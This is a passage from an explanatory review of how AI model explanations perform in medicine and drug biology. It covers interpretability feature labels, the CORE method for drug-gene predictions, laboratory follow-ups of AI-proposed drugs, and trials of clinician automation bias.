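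Shen also gives the probe's findings to language models as written evidence, with one line for each feature and the outcome it has been associated with. In one example, deepseek-v4-flash first predicted that an observational study of rectal cancer would finish, because such studies usually do. Given evidence that trials requiring a tissue diagnosis of cancer had more often stopped early, the model changed its answer to the correct one. With the evidence, its accuracy on trial completion rose from 61.0% to 71.2%, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 62.9% to 70.8%.

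When Shen reversed the direction of every line of evidence, deepseek-v4-flash became 18.2 points less accurate than with no evidence. It followed the evidence even when it was false, much as medical models follow a colleague's wrong guess. GPT-5.6-terra was more selective and gained nothing from the reversed lines. A reader can check what evidence the language model received, but not how the model weighed it. The evidence also doesn't show what causes a trial to fail. Requiring a tissue diagnosis may be a sign of the kind of cancer trial that often fails, in which case dropping the requirement would not save the trial.

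### Feature names and repeated training

A feature's name is somebody's interpretation, though people often read it as a definitive label. When Ahsan and Wallace looked up a feature that was often active in their discharge summaries, the public database described it as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it responded to heart valve replacement. Another feature, labelled as concerning highway development, responded to blood vessels and dialysis, probably because both subjects use the word "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new names based on clinical text. The race feature is a more serious example, because the label "African American" omits that the feature also responds to jail.

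Shen tested each name by giving a second language model only the name and asking it to pick out the passages in which the feature was active. Only 1,772 of 11,082 names passed. Even a pass is modest evidence, because 20% of the random directions that Shen generated for comparison also passed, compared with 46% of the features that the trial-completion probe selected. A harder test, which included passages with weak activity, separated the two groups better, with 25% of the selected features passing and 4% of the random directions. A name that passes describes the passages well, but the model may not use that pattern as a unit.

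The features can also change. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. An auditor who repeats the analysis with a new autoencoder next year may not find the same race feature, even if the language model is unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, however, trained a new autoencoder on one of their medical models and recovered similar patterns for all 17 groups of diagnoses, with an average similarity of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is identical. But each of these patterns combines many features and covers a whole organ system, so it is probably more stable than a single feature for a single patient characteristic.

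### Clinicians and closed models

Few of these tools have been tested with clinicians. Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student to compare pairs of answers to questions about bones and muscles. The raters did not know how the model had been prompted. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer the model wrote while the relevant pattern was more active. Across all pairs with a preference, the prediction was right 56% of the time, which could be chance. In the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, it was right 76% of the time.

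This suggests that the pattern is related to quality, at least when the difference is large. But the raters saw only the answers, so the study doesn't test whether a doctor would understand a list of active features or make better decisions with one. The study also had only two raters and covered one specialty, so it is limited evidence that activations predict what clinicians value.

These experiments require access to the model's activations. The race results come mainly from two small open models, with a brief check on a larger one. Lindsey and colleagues could draw graphs for Claude because they work for Anthropic, which makes it. The clinics in Nairobi that use GPT-4o don't have that access, and neither does an independent researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4o has a feature for race that also responds to mentions of jail. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for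 several open models, but a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one. Outsiders can still test a closed model by writing a patient's race into a note and comparing the answers, but they depend on the developer to check whether the model infers race from a note that doesn't mention it.

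## Explanations of predictions that guide experiments

A biologist who asks a model "Why would this drug change this gene?" may be asking about cells or about the model. An answer about cells is a hypothesis, for example that the drug blocks a protein that normally suppresses the gene. An answer about the model identifies what led it to predict a change, which might be something it learned about the drug, a result in the prompt, or merely the fact that the gene changes in almost every experiment. As with the asthma rule, an accurate explanation of the model's prediction can be misleading about the biology.

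The explanations that language models write for their predictions usually describe what happens in cells. For example, in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.5-9B whether gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, changes the activity of GADD45B, a stress-response gene, in a melanoma cell line. The model answered yes. Its explanation was that gemfibrozil activates PPARα, a protein that controls fat metabolism, and that the resulting metabolic change stresses the cells, producing signals that switch the gene on. The model added that oleic acid, a fatty acid that acts on the same protein, had changed the gene's activity in an earlier experiment.

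Each step is plausible, but in the experiment gemfibrozil had no measurable effect on the gene. The explanation was therefore a poor guide to how the cells would respond. It could still accurately describe the model's reasoning if the model answered yes because of the oleic acid result. One could test this by deleting that result from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

### How often models predict a change

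For 74,642 combinations of a drug and a gene, Yuan and colleagues asked whether the drug changed the gene's activity in these melanoma cells. The combinations covered 265 drugs and 2,000 genes. A gene counted as changed if its activity differed from that in untreated cells by more than a set amount and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The correct answer was yes for 29.0% of the combinations.

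Yuan and colleagues gave six language models a prompt in the style of VCWorld, an earlier method for simulating cells with language models. Of the questions each model answered, the answer was yes for 92.1% with Mistral-7B, 80.2% with Llama-3.2-3B and 54.2% with DeepSeek-R1-7B. The researchers suggest that a model asked for a mechanism can usually find one, because some stress response or broad pathway connects most drugs to most genes. They suggest the model then treats that mechanism as evidence.

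The prompt probably made this worse. It instructed the model to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism" and to refer only briefly to drugs that had left the gene unchanged. The three other models did much better with the same prompt, answering yes to between 17.3% (GPT-5.4 mini) and 29.3% of questions. Qwen3.5-9B may even have missed real changes more often than it predicted false ones, since missed changes made up 3,878 of the 5,451 wrong answers that a different prompt corrected.

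The figure of 29.0% also depends on how Yuan and colleagues built the test. For each drug, they included 200 unaffected genes and an average of 82 that changed. Those 82 would be only about 4% of all 2,000 genes, so a laboratory relying on a model that predicts too many changes would follow even more false leads than the benchmark suggests.

### Two genes and ten drugs

A stricter threshold can correct a model that says yes too often. It is harder to notice a predictor that gets most answers right while ignoring the drug. Suppose researchers test ten drugs on two genes, and a predictor gives each gene the same score whatever the drug:

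| | Drugs that change the gene | Drugs that don't | Score for every drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gene B | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia models. Here it is the probability that a random drug–gene pair with a change scores higher than a random pair without one, with ties counted as half.

Comparing each of the ten pairs with a change to each of the ten without gives 100 comparisons. In 81 of them, the pair with a change involves gene A and the other involves gene B, so the predictor ranks them correctly (0.9 against 0.1). In one, the genes are reversed and the ranking is wrong. The other 18 compare two drugs for the same gene, so they are ties and count as 9 in total. The AUROC of (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90 looks excellent overall, but within each gene every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50, the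 same as guessing. The predictor therefore cannot help a biologist tell which drug changes gene B.

Yuan and colleagues built this predictor from real data. Its score for a gene is the share of drugs that changed the gene in earlier experiments:

score(gene) = earlier drugs that changed the gene / earlier drugs with a result for the gene

With results from 50 earlier drugs, it reached an overall AUROC of 0.990 and got 97.8% of answers right, much better than any language model with the standard prompt.

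The next table compares it with the two strongest language models. Yuan and colleagues multiply a language model's scores by the share of questions it answered, so a model that guesses can score well below 0.5. The table reverses this adjustment by dividing the scores by the same share. The rows marked CORE show results for their remedy.

| Method | Overall AUROC | AUROC within genes |
|---|---|---|
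| Gene frequency, ignoring the drug | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard prompt | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with CORE | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini with CORE | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| CORE without a language model | 0.99 | 0.57 |

With the standard prompt, all six models scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within genes. Given one drug that changes a gene and one that doesn't, they would pick the right one at most 55% of the time, even though they wrote detailed mechanisms for each drug.

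STATE and PerturbDiff, two specialised models trained on cell data, have this problem too. On the same melanoma data, they scored about 0.99 overall but 0.49 and 0.51 within genes. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple averages can match complex models of cells in some settings, but that measures tailored to the specific drug or genetic change can reveal advantages of deep learning. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) therefore compares its model with a baseline that predicts the same average response to everything.

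*CellVerse* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that no language model it tested was significantly better than random guessing at predicting drug responses. However, *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that numerical summaries of the literature on each gene helped a separate network predict some responses to genetic changes. Written knowledge about genes can therefore help with prediction, even if a model that uses it to propose a mechanism benefits little.

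### Comparing drugs that did and didn't change the gene

Yuan and colleagues blame the poor results on judging each drug by itself. Their remedy, CORE, compares it with similar drugs whose effect on the same gene is already known:

1. A graph merged from five biomedical databases links drugs, genes, proteins, pathways and diseases. Two drugs count as similar if they have similar distances to the same genes in this graph.
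2. For the gene in question, CORE separates the earlier drugs that changed it from those that didn't.
3. Each earlier drug gets a vote, weighted by the square root of its similarity to the new drug. The score is the weight of the votes for a change divided by the weight of all votes.
4. CORE averages this score with one from genes that reacted similarly in earlier experiments.

The simpler version, CORE-Voting, uses this number as its prediction. CORE-Reasoning gives a language model the number, the most similar drugs on each side, and any paths through the graph, and the model writes an assessment and its own probability.

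For gemfibrozil and GADD45B, oleic acid contributed a weight of 0.382 in favour of a change. Drugs such as ritonavir and clopidogrel contributed 3.346 against it. The score from the votes is 0.382 / (0.382 + 3.346), or about 0.10, and averaging it with the score from related genes gives 0.095. With this evidence, Qwen3.5-9B still cited the resemblance to oleic acid but gave more weight to the other drugs and correctly answered no.

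The vote was imperfect. Four of the eleven earlier drugs had changed GADD45B, but the vote gave no weight to three of them. The gene-frequency baseline would also have predicted no change, with a score of 4/11, or 0.36.

Within genes, CORE-Voting scored 0.574 with results from 50 earlier drugs and 0.627 with all 114 available. It averaged 0.703 in four other cell lines, where researchers had silenced one gene at a time instead of adding a drug, and where each line had over 1,000 earlier experiments to draw on. With five or fewer earlier drugs in the melanoma cells, CORE-Voting did no better than chance. It would therefore help least when a laboratory is starting on a new cell type, which is when predictions would be most useful.

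The language models' overall scores improved far more. Mistral-7B's share of yes answers, for example, fell from 92.1% to 26.1%. But the new prompt includes the gene's frequency and a finished score, and either would be enough for an overall AUROC of about 0.99. Within genes, GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 0.55 to 0.56, and no language model beat CORE-Voting in any of the five cell lines. Yuan and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the small differences could be noise.

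The original problem was also probably not a lack of comparisons. The standard prompt for gemfibrozil already listed ten other drugs with their effects on GADD45B, including six that caused no change. It lacked the similarity weights, the computed score and an instruction to take those six seriously. CORE adds all three at once, so comparing it with the standard prompt doesn't show which of them helped.

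### Whether CORE explains more or only predicts better

CORE improves the predictions, mainly through the vote. The drugs and their weights are also hard to improve on as an explanation of how CORE-Voting reached its answer, because they are the calculation.

It is less clear whether CORE-Reasoning's explanations are faithful. Its prompt tells the model to keep the supplied score unless there is a clear reason to adjust it, and for gemfibrozil the model repeated 0.095 exactly. Its stated reason, that the evidence against a change outweighed the evidence from oleic acid, may well be faithful. But the model could also have copied the score and then written an argument to fit it. A tester could check by changing the score but not the list of drugs.

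The model sometimes departs from the score. Elimusertib, a cancer drug, had no entry in the graph, so CORE substituted drugs with similarly spelled names and gave a score of 0.41 for one gene. The model predicted a change with certainty and was wrong. For mitoxantrone and a relative of GADD45B, the votes were almost evenly split, but the model correctly predicted a change because a direct link in the graph recorded that the drug raises the gene's activity. That link is a good reason for the prediction, but using it is closer to looking up a known result than to working out a mechanism.

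A list of similar drugs explains very little of the biology, such as why clopidogrel doesn't affect GADD45B, but it gives the biologist evidence for and against the prediction, which she can look up. The model's original answer included two of the six drugs without an effect, but only with an argument that they worked too differently from gemfibrozil to matter.

### What laboratory tests of two drugs confirmed

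An experiment can test whether a drug has the predicted effect, or whether it has that effect for the stated reason. *HypoEvolve* (2026) describes a system of language models that develops hypotheses. One is that sulfasalazine, an existing drug, kills certain sarcomas by blocking their uptake of cystine, which they need to protect their fats from damage. The cells would then die by ferroptosis, a form of cell death caused by such damage. If the drug kills the cells, the prediction was right. To test whether ferroptosis is the reason, the system proposes adding ferrostatin-1, which blocks it. If the cells now survive, ferroptosis was killing them, but if they still die, the drug must work in some other way.

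In October 2025, Google released C2S-Scale, a language model developed with Yale that reads a cell's gene activity written out as text. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how the team used it to simulate the effects of over 4,000 drugs. They wanted a drug that makes tumour cells display more antigens, the protein fragments by which immune cells recognise them, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, is already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this.

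The team tested the drug on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon had a modest one. Together they raised it by roughly 50%. This supports the prediction well because the model had predicted both the increase and its dependence on interferon. Azizi and Perozzi report the result for only one drug, so it doesn't show how often the model's predictions are correct.

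It also leaves the mechanism open. Azizi and Perozzi don't report any mechanism proposed by the model. They describe silmitasertib as an inhibitor of the enzyme CK2, but it also inhibits related enzymes called CLK and DYRK, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *CK2 Inhibitors (drug in development)*, so blocking CK2 may not be what caused the increase. Researchers could test this by silencing CK2 alone, without the drug, and checking whether interferon still has the larger effect. They could also look for the step at which the drug acts. Barz, Porebski and colleagues, in *A chemical screen underscores the essential role of STAT1-dependent IFNγ signaling*, found that interferon needs the protein STAT1 to increase the molecules that display antigens, so researchers could measure whether silmitasertib makes STAT1 more active or acts later. The accompanying paper, *Scaling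 Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, claims confirmation only for the drug's effect in combination with interferon, and Azizi and Perozzi write that teams at Yale are still exploring the mechanism.

Robin, the system that proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, gave biological reasons for its proposal. Cells at the back of the eye normally swallow debris from the light-sensing cells, but they do this less well in people with the disease. Robin therefore looked for drugs that would help the cells swallow more debris. One of the first five candidates that Ghareeb and colleagues tested, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK and increased the cells' uptake. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, came from a second round and seemed to work even better.

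The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Robin's own analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Robin had suggested testing uptake with fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were available. The experiment supports the prediction that ROCK inhibitors make these cells take up more material, at least when that material is beads. It doesn't show that the drugs would help clear debris in an ageing eye or save anyone's sight.

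Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The gene ABCA1, which codes for a pump that removes fats from cells, was three times as active as in untreated cells. This is a reasonable lead, but the rise in ABCA1 could be a result of the increased uptake rather than its cause. Ghareeb and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the changes are specific to the drug. Blocking ABCA1 and checking whether the drug still increases uptake would test the gene's role more directly.

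They also investigated why Robin had suggested Y-27632 in the first place. Its literature search had found a single paper showing that the drug helps poorly performing cells from human donors to swallow more. This explains the system and not the eye, but it is useful to a laboratory deciding what to test. Anyone who counted that paper and Robin's suggestion as two independent reasons to try the drug would be counting one experiment twice. (To confirm that the paper was the source, one could remove it from the search results and see whether Robin still proposes the drug.)

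### Whether experiments make explanations unnecessary

Explaining a prediction may seem pointless if a laboratory is going to test it anyway. *Genesis* (2024), which describes a project to automate biology research, even suggests that a language model's hallucinations may be useful as hypotheses, because experiments can test them objectively. This view has considerable merit. We can accept that the treated cells displayed more antigens without knowing why C2S-Scale selected silmitasertib, and a laboratory that ignored every idea without a convincing rationale would miss some good ones.

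Experiments take time and use up material, and most false leads look like real ones before they are tested. Suppose 40 of 4,000 drugs have some desired effect, and a model flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. The laboratory then has 32 real leads and 396 false ones. At ten tests a week, checking them all takes about 43 weeks. If explanations let a biologist discard half of the false leads without losing a real one, she would save almost 20 weeks.

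Explanations can do this only if they look worse for false leads than for real ones, and the gemfibrozil example shows why a false lead's mechanism may look just as plausible. Evidence that similar drugs have failed is more useful, as are quick checks on existing data. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested biological claims generated by KOSMOS, an AI system for research, against simple null models, which show how well a claim would do if its specific content didn't matter. One claim was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment.

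The argument from experiments also does not account for how candidates are chosen for laboratory testing. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) observes that language models can now reliably produce plausible hypotheses, but that deciding which are correct is harder. Robin proposed 30 drugs in its first round, and a language model ranked them in a tournament, partly by the strength of the scientific rationale. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a similar tournament in Google's Co-Scientist, which has proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that worked in cell culture. Both systems rank candidates before laboratory testing.

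The explanations have already helped to decide which drugs the laboratory tests. If it tests only the top five, it can find that one of them doesn't work, but not that the twentieth would have. If the ranking favours drugs with persuasive rationales, nobody will notice the effective drugs it places too low to be tested. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) warns that language models may favour well-known mechanisms over new ones, which would make laboratories miss the discoveries that researchers hope for. A laboratory could check for this by adding a few low-ranked drugs to each round of tests.

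It would also help to know what a score is based on. A team that wants to change one gene might test the ten drugs with the highest scores. If the scores mostly reflect how often that gene changes, the team might as well pick ten drugs at random. The team could find this out in an afternoon by comparing the scores with the gene-frequency baseline, rather than through failed experiments.

A drug's mechanism matters more once the drug moves from cells towards patients. Doctors can use a drug without knowing how it works, as they do with lithium, but knowing the mechanism helps developers decide which version to develop and whom to enrol in a trial. If silmitasertib works through CK2, a more selective CK2 inhibitor should keep the benefit and might have fewer side effects, but if silmitasertib works through CLK or DYRK, the more selective drug would lose the benefit.

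Even a successful treatment might not reveal which mechanism was responsible. Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that CK2 stabilises PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours suppress the immune response. A patient's tumour could therefore shrink on silmitasertib because the drug reduced PD-L1, not because the tumour displayed more antigens. A faithful account of how C2S-Scale made its prediction couldn't show which had happened, so researchers would have to measure both PD-L1 and antigen display in the tumour.

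## How clinicians and patients use the explanations they are given

A laboratory that follows a persuasive but wrong rationale may lose a few weeks on a useless drug, while a doctor who follows one may treat the wrong disease. People who favor giving doctors explanations assume that explanations will make doctors more likely both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice, but an explanation can have one effect without the other.

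### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A person relies on a model appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately. They record how often physicians who start with a wrong answer switch to the model's correct one, and how often physicians who start with the right answer keep it when the model's answer is wrong.

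A physician who always copied the model would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Always copying is the extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A physician who ignored the model would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The clinicians in Nairobi erred in this direction, as they often ignored valid red alerts.

Average accuracy hides the difference. Suppose doctors decide 100 cases with the help of a model that is right in 90 of them, first without explanations and then with them (the numbers are invented):

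| | Cases | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 84 |

Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the doctors now catch only three of the model's ten errors instead of seven. The explanations raise accuracy by 10 points where the model is right and lower it by 40 where it is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 80% of the time. In a trial where the model is wrong in half the cases, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 75% to 60%. Several of the experiments below contain far more errors than a good model would make, so their overall losses in accuracy would be smaller in practice. How often people reject a wrong answer is therefore a more useful result than the change in overall accuracy.

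### Heat maps from biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how clinicians use explanations in *JAMA*. They gave 457 US clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

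Other models were deliberately biased; one, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points could easily be chance, so the heat maps did no measurable harm, but they also didn't help clinicians notice the bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop to argue that transparency can be counterproductive, which the comparison doesn't support.

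The result may not carry over to language models. Unlike a heat map, a written explanation names findings that a clinician can check in the notes, which might help her catch an error, but it also gives her an argument for the model's answer when that answer is wrong.

Wrong advice by itself can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

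### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

The closest equivalent for language models is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

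These physicians named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. If accuracy did not fall in the three cases without planted errors, it must have fallen by about 37 points in the three cases with them. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants used it.

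This trial is good evidence that training doesn't protect physicians from wrong advice. It doesn't show how explanations affect physicians' decisions, because the researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how it was explained.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that physicians weren't copying the model. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored PreA, or if its assessments matched what they would have written anyway. A test of appropriate reliance would need to examine the cases in which the physician and the model disagreed.

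### Changing the explanation

Other researchers have varied the explanation itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases with scans. One group worked without a model. The other three received GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

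Radiologists who read a chain of thought were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without a model, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to judge whether the advice is correct. This is the most encouraging result in the field, but their data on how often radiologists followed the advice suggest a different reading:

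| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and with incorrect explanations. For the list of five, the table counts only the first diagnosis.)

Radiologists shown a chain of thought followed correct advice somewhat more often than those given little or no explanation. They followed wrong advice about as often, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. They followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was wrong (94%) than when the explanation was right (91%). Perhaps they recognised the disease on the scan and paid little attention to the text, in which case the text didn't help them judge the advice.

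Some of the gain also came from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct diagnosis can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the chain of thought had no significant advantage, though this comparison excluded some of the cases where advice mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the chain of thought.

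Less experienced readers seem to fare worse. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

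The largest comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin disease. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants saw an AI prediction with a confidence level alone, similar images, a heat map, or a language model's plain-language explanation. The written explanations made laypeople more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Physicians were much better at resisting wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect as fading sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

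The same explanation can be reasonably safe for a physician but risky for her patient. Consistent with this, Afolabi and colleagues found that laypeople trusted three chatbots about equally, although physicians rated some as more accurate than others.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations should be the easiest kind of explanation to check. Chanda and colleagues built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

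Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted CORA's correct answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. These overall rates conceal a large difference:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
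| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suspect that many of these passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

The study can't show that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Every physician saw citations, and the study didn't control how convincing the passages were. A physician may have rated the passages more generously because CORA's answer had already persuaded her. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

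One finding doesn't depend on the direction of cause and effect. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can't really support a wrong answer. Yet in 23 of those 48 decisions, the physician believed that a passage supported a wrong answer, although she had just chosen the right one herself.

Average accuracy would be a poor guide to improving such a system. Based on the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, while the physicians were right in 82.6%. Physicians who copied every answer from CORA would therefore have scored higher, but they would have caught none of its errors.

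### Which explanations people prefer

Explanations make clinicians trust a system more. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated how much they would trust AI systems in 16 invented scenarios. Explainability raised their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (effects of 0.63 and 0.10), and a familiar interface had a larger effect still (0.71). Trusting a system in a scenario isn't the same as following its advice about a patient, but the result suggests that developers could win trust with an explanation that doesn't improve accuracy.

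People also prefer different kinds of explanation. For the man between 60 and 70 whom a model diagnosed with heart disease, a causal explanation might be his age and the flat ST segment. A mechanistic one might be that narrowed arteries deprive the heart muscle of blood during exercise. A counterfactual one might be that the model would have answered no if he had been 45. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study of physicians and people standing in for patients, published in November. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones than the physicians were.

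Patients may like counterfactuals because they seem to show what to change. This can mislead patients, because a change that would alter the model's answer may not alter the disease. For example, changing a blood value might lower a patient's predicted risk without making the patient healthier.

People can also be satisfied with an explanation they don't understand. To measure understanding, researchers would have to test whether people can predict the model's answer for another patient or spot a mistake in its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although those given a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion at least twice as often as the others. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with four explanation formats.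 They trusted and preferred highlighted text but were no more accurate with it. The cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because average accuracy was over 95% even when the AI made more mistakes.

Interviews are better suited to finding out what clinicians want explained. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. The prediction used seven clinical values:

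- SHAP, a method that estimates how much each value pushed the predicted risk up or down, shown as a chart
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave changes in the values that would have altered the prediction
- an "anchor", a short rule stating which values are enough to fix the prediction

Most participants preferred SHAP because they could read its chart at a glance. They valued the counterfactual for suggesting what to do, though Haas and colleagues warn against reading treatment steps from it without care. They found the anchor too superficial. The researchers recommend a quick overview, with more detail for those who want it. This advice suits a table of laboratory values, but a language model given a page of notes has no short list of inputs to chart.

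*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts wanted to provide technical characteristics and performance figures, but the clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use the output in their work and what to do next. On this evidence, many requests for an "explanation" are requests for guidance, which a good justification can provide without being faithful to the model.

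### Second opinions, alternatives and answering first

If explanations alone don't help people reject bad advice, developers could add other information alongside them. Warnings about uncertainty have the best evidence so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a score estimating the recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

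The traffic light showed the average rating of three language models from different families, so it worked like a second opinion rather than a measure of ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Such models can probably detect an error that a researcher has planted in otherwise good advice. They may be worse at detecting errors that ChatGPT makes itself, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes. A green light could then make a shared mistake harder to catch.

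Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend showing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment suggests that listing alternatives is not enough. Physicians saw a list of five diagnoses with a short case for each, but not the findings that counted against it. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. A fair test of contrary evidence would give physicians the same wrong answer with and without it. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar test for citations, pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

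Asking clinicians for their own judgement first should make them rely less on the model. In Xu, Duhaime and colleagues' experiments, when the advice was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they saw it before forming a view. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) covers the interface choices that follow from that study, including having users commit to a hypothesis before seeing the AI's output.

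Asking physicians to commit to an answer first gives them only limited protection against wrong advice. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had done so, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Committing first may also make physicians resist good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before a physician's first hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. But in a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so asking for their judgement first need not cancel the benefit.

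### Whether clinicians can check what they read

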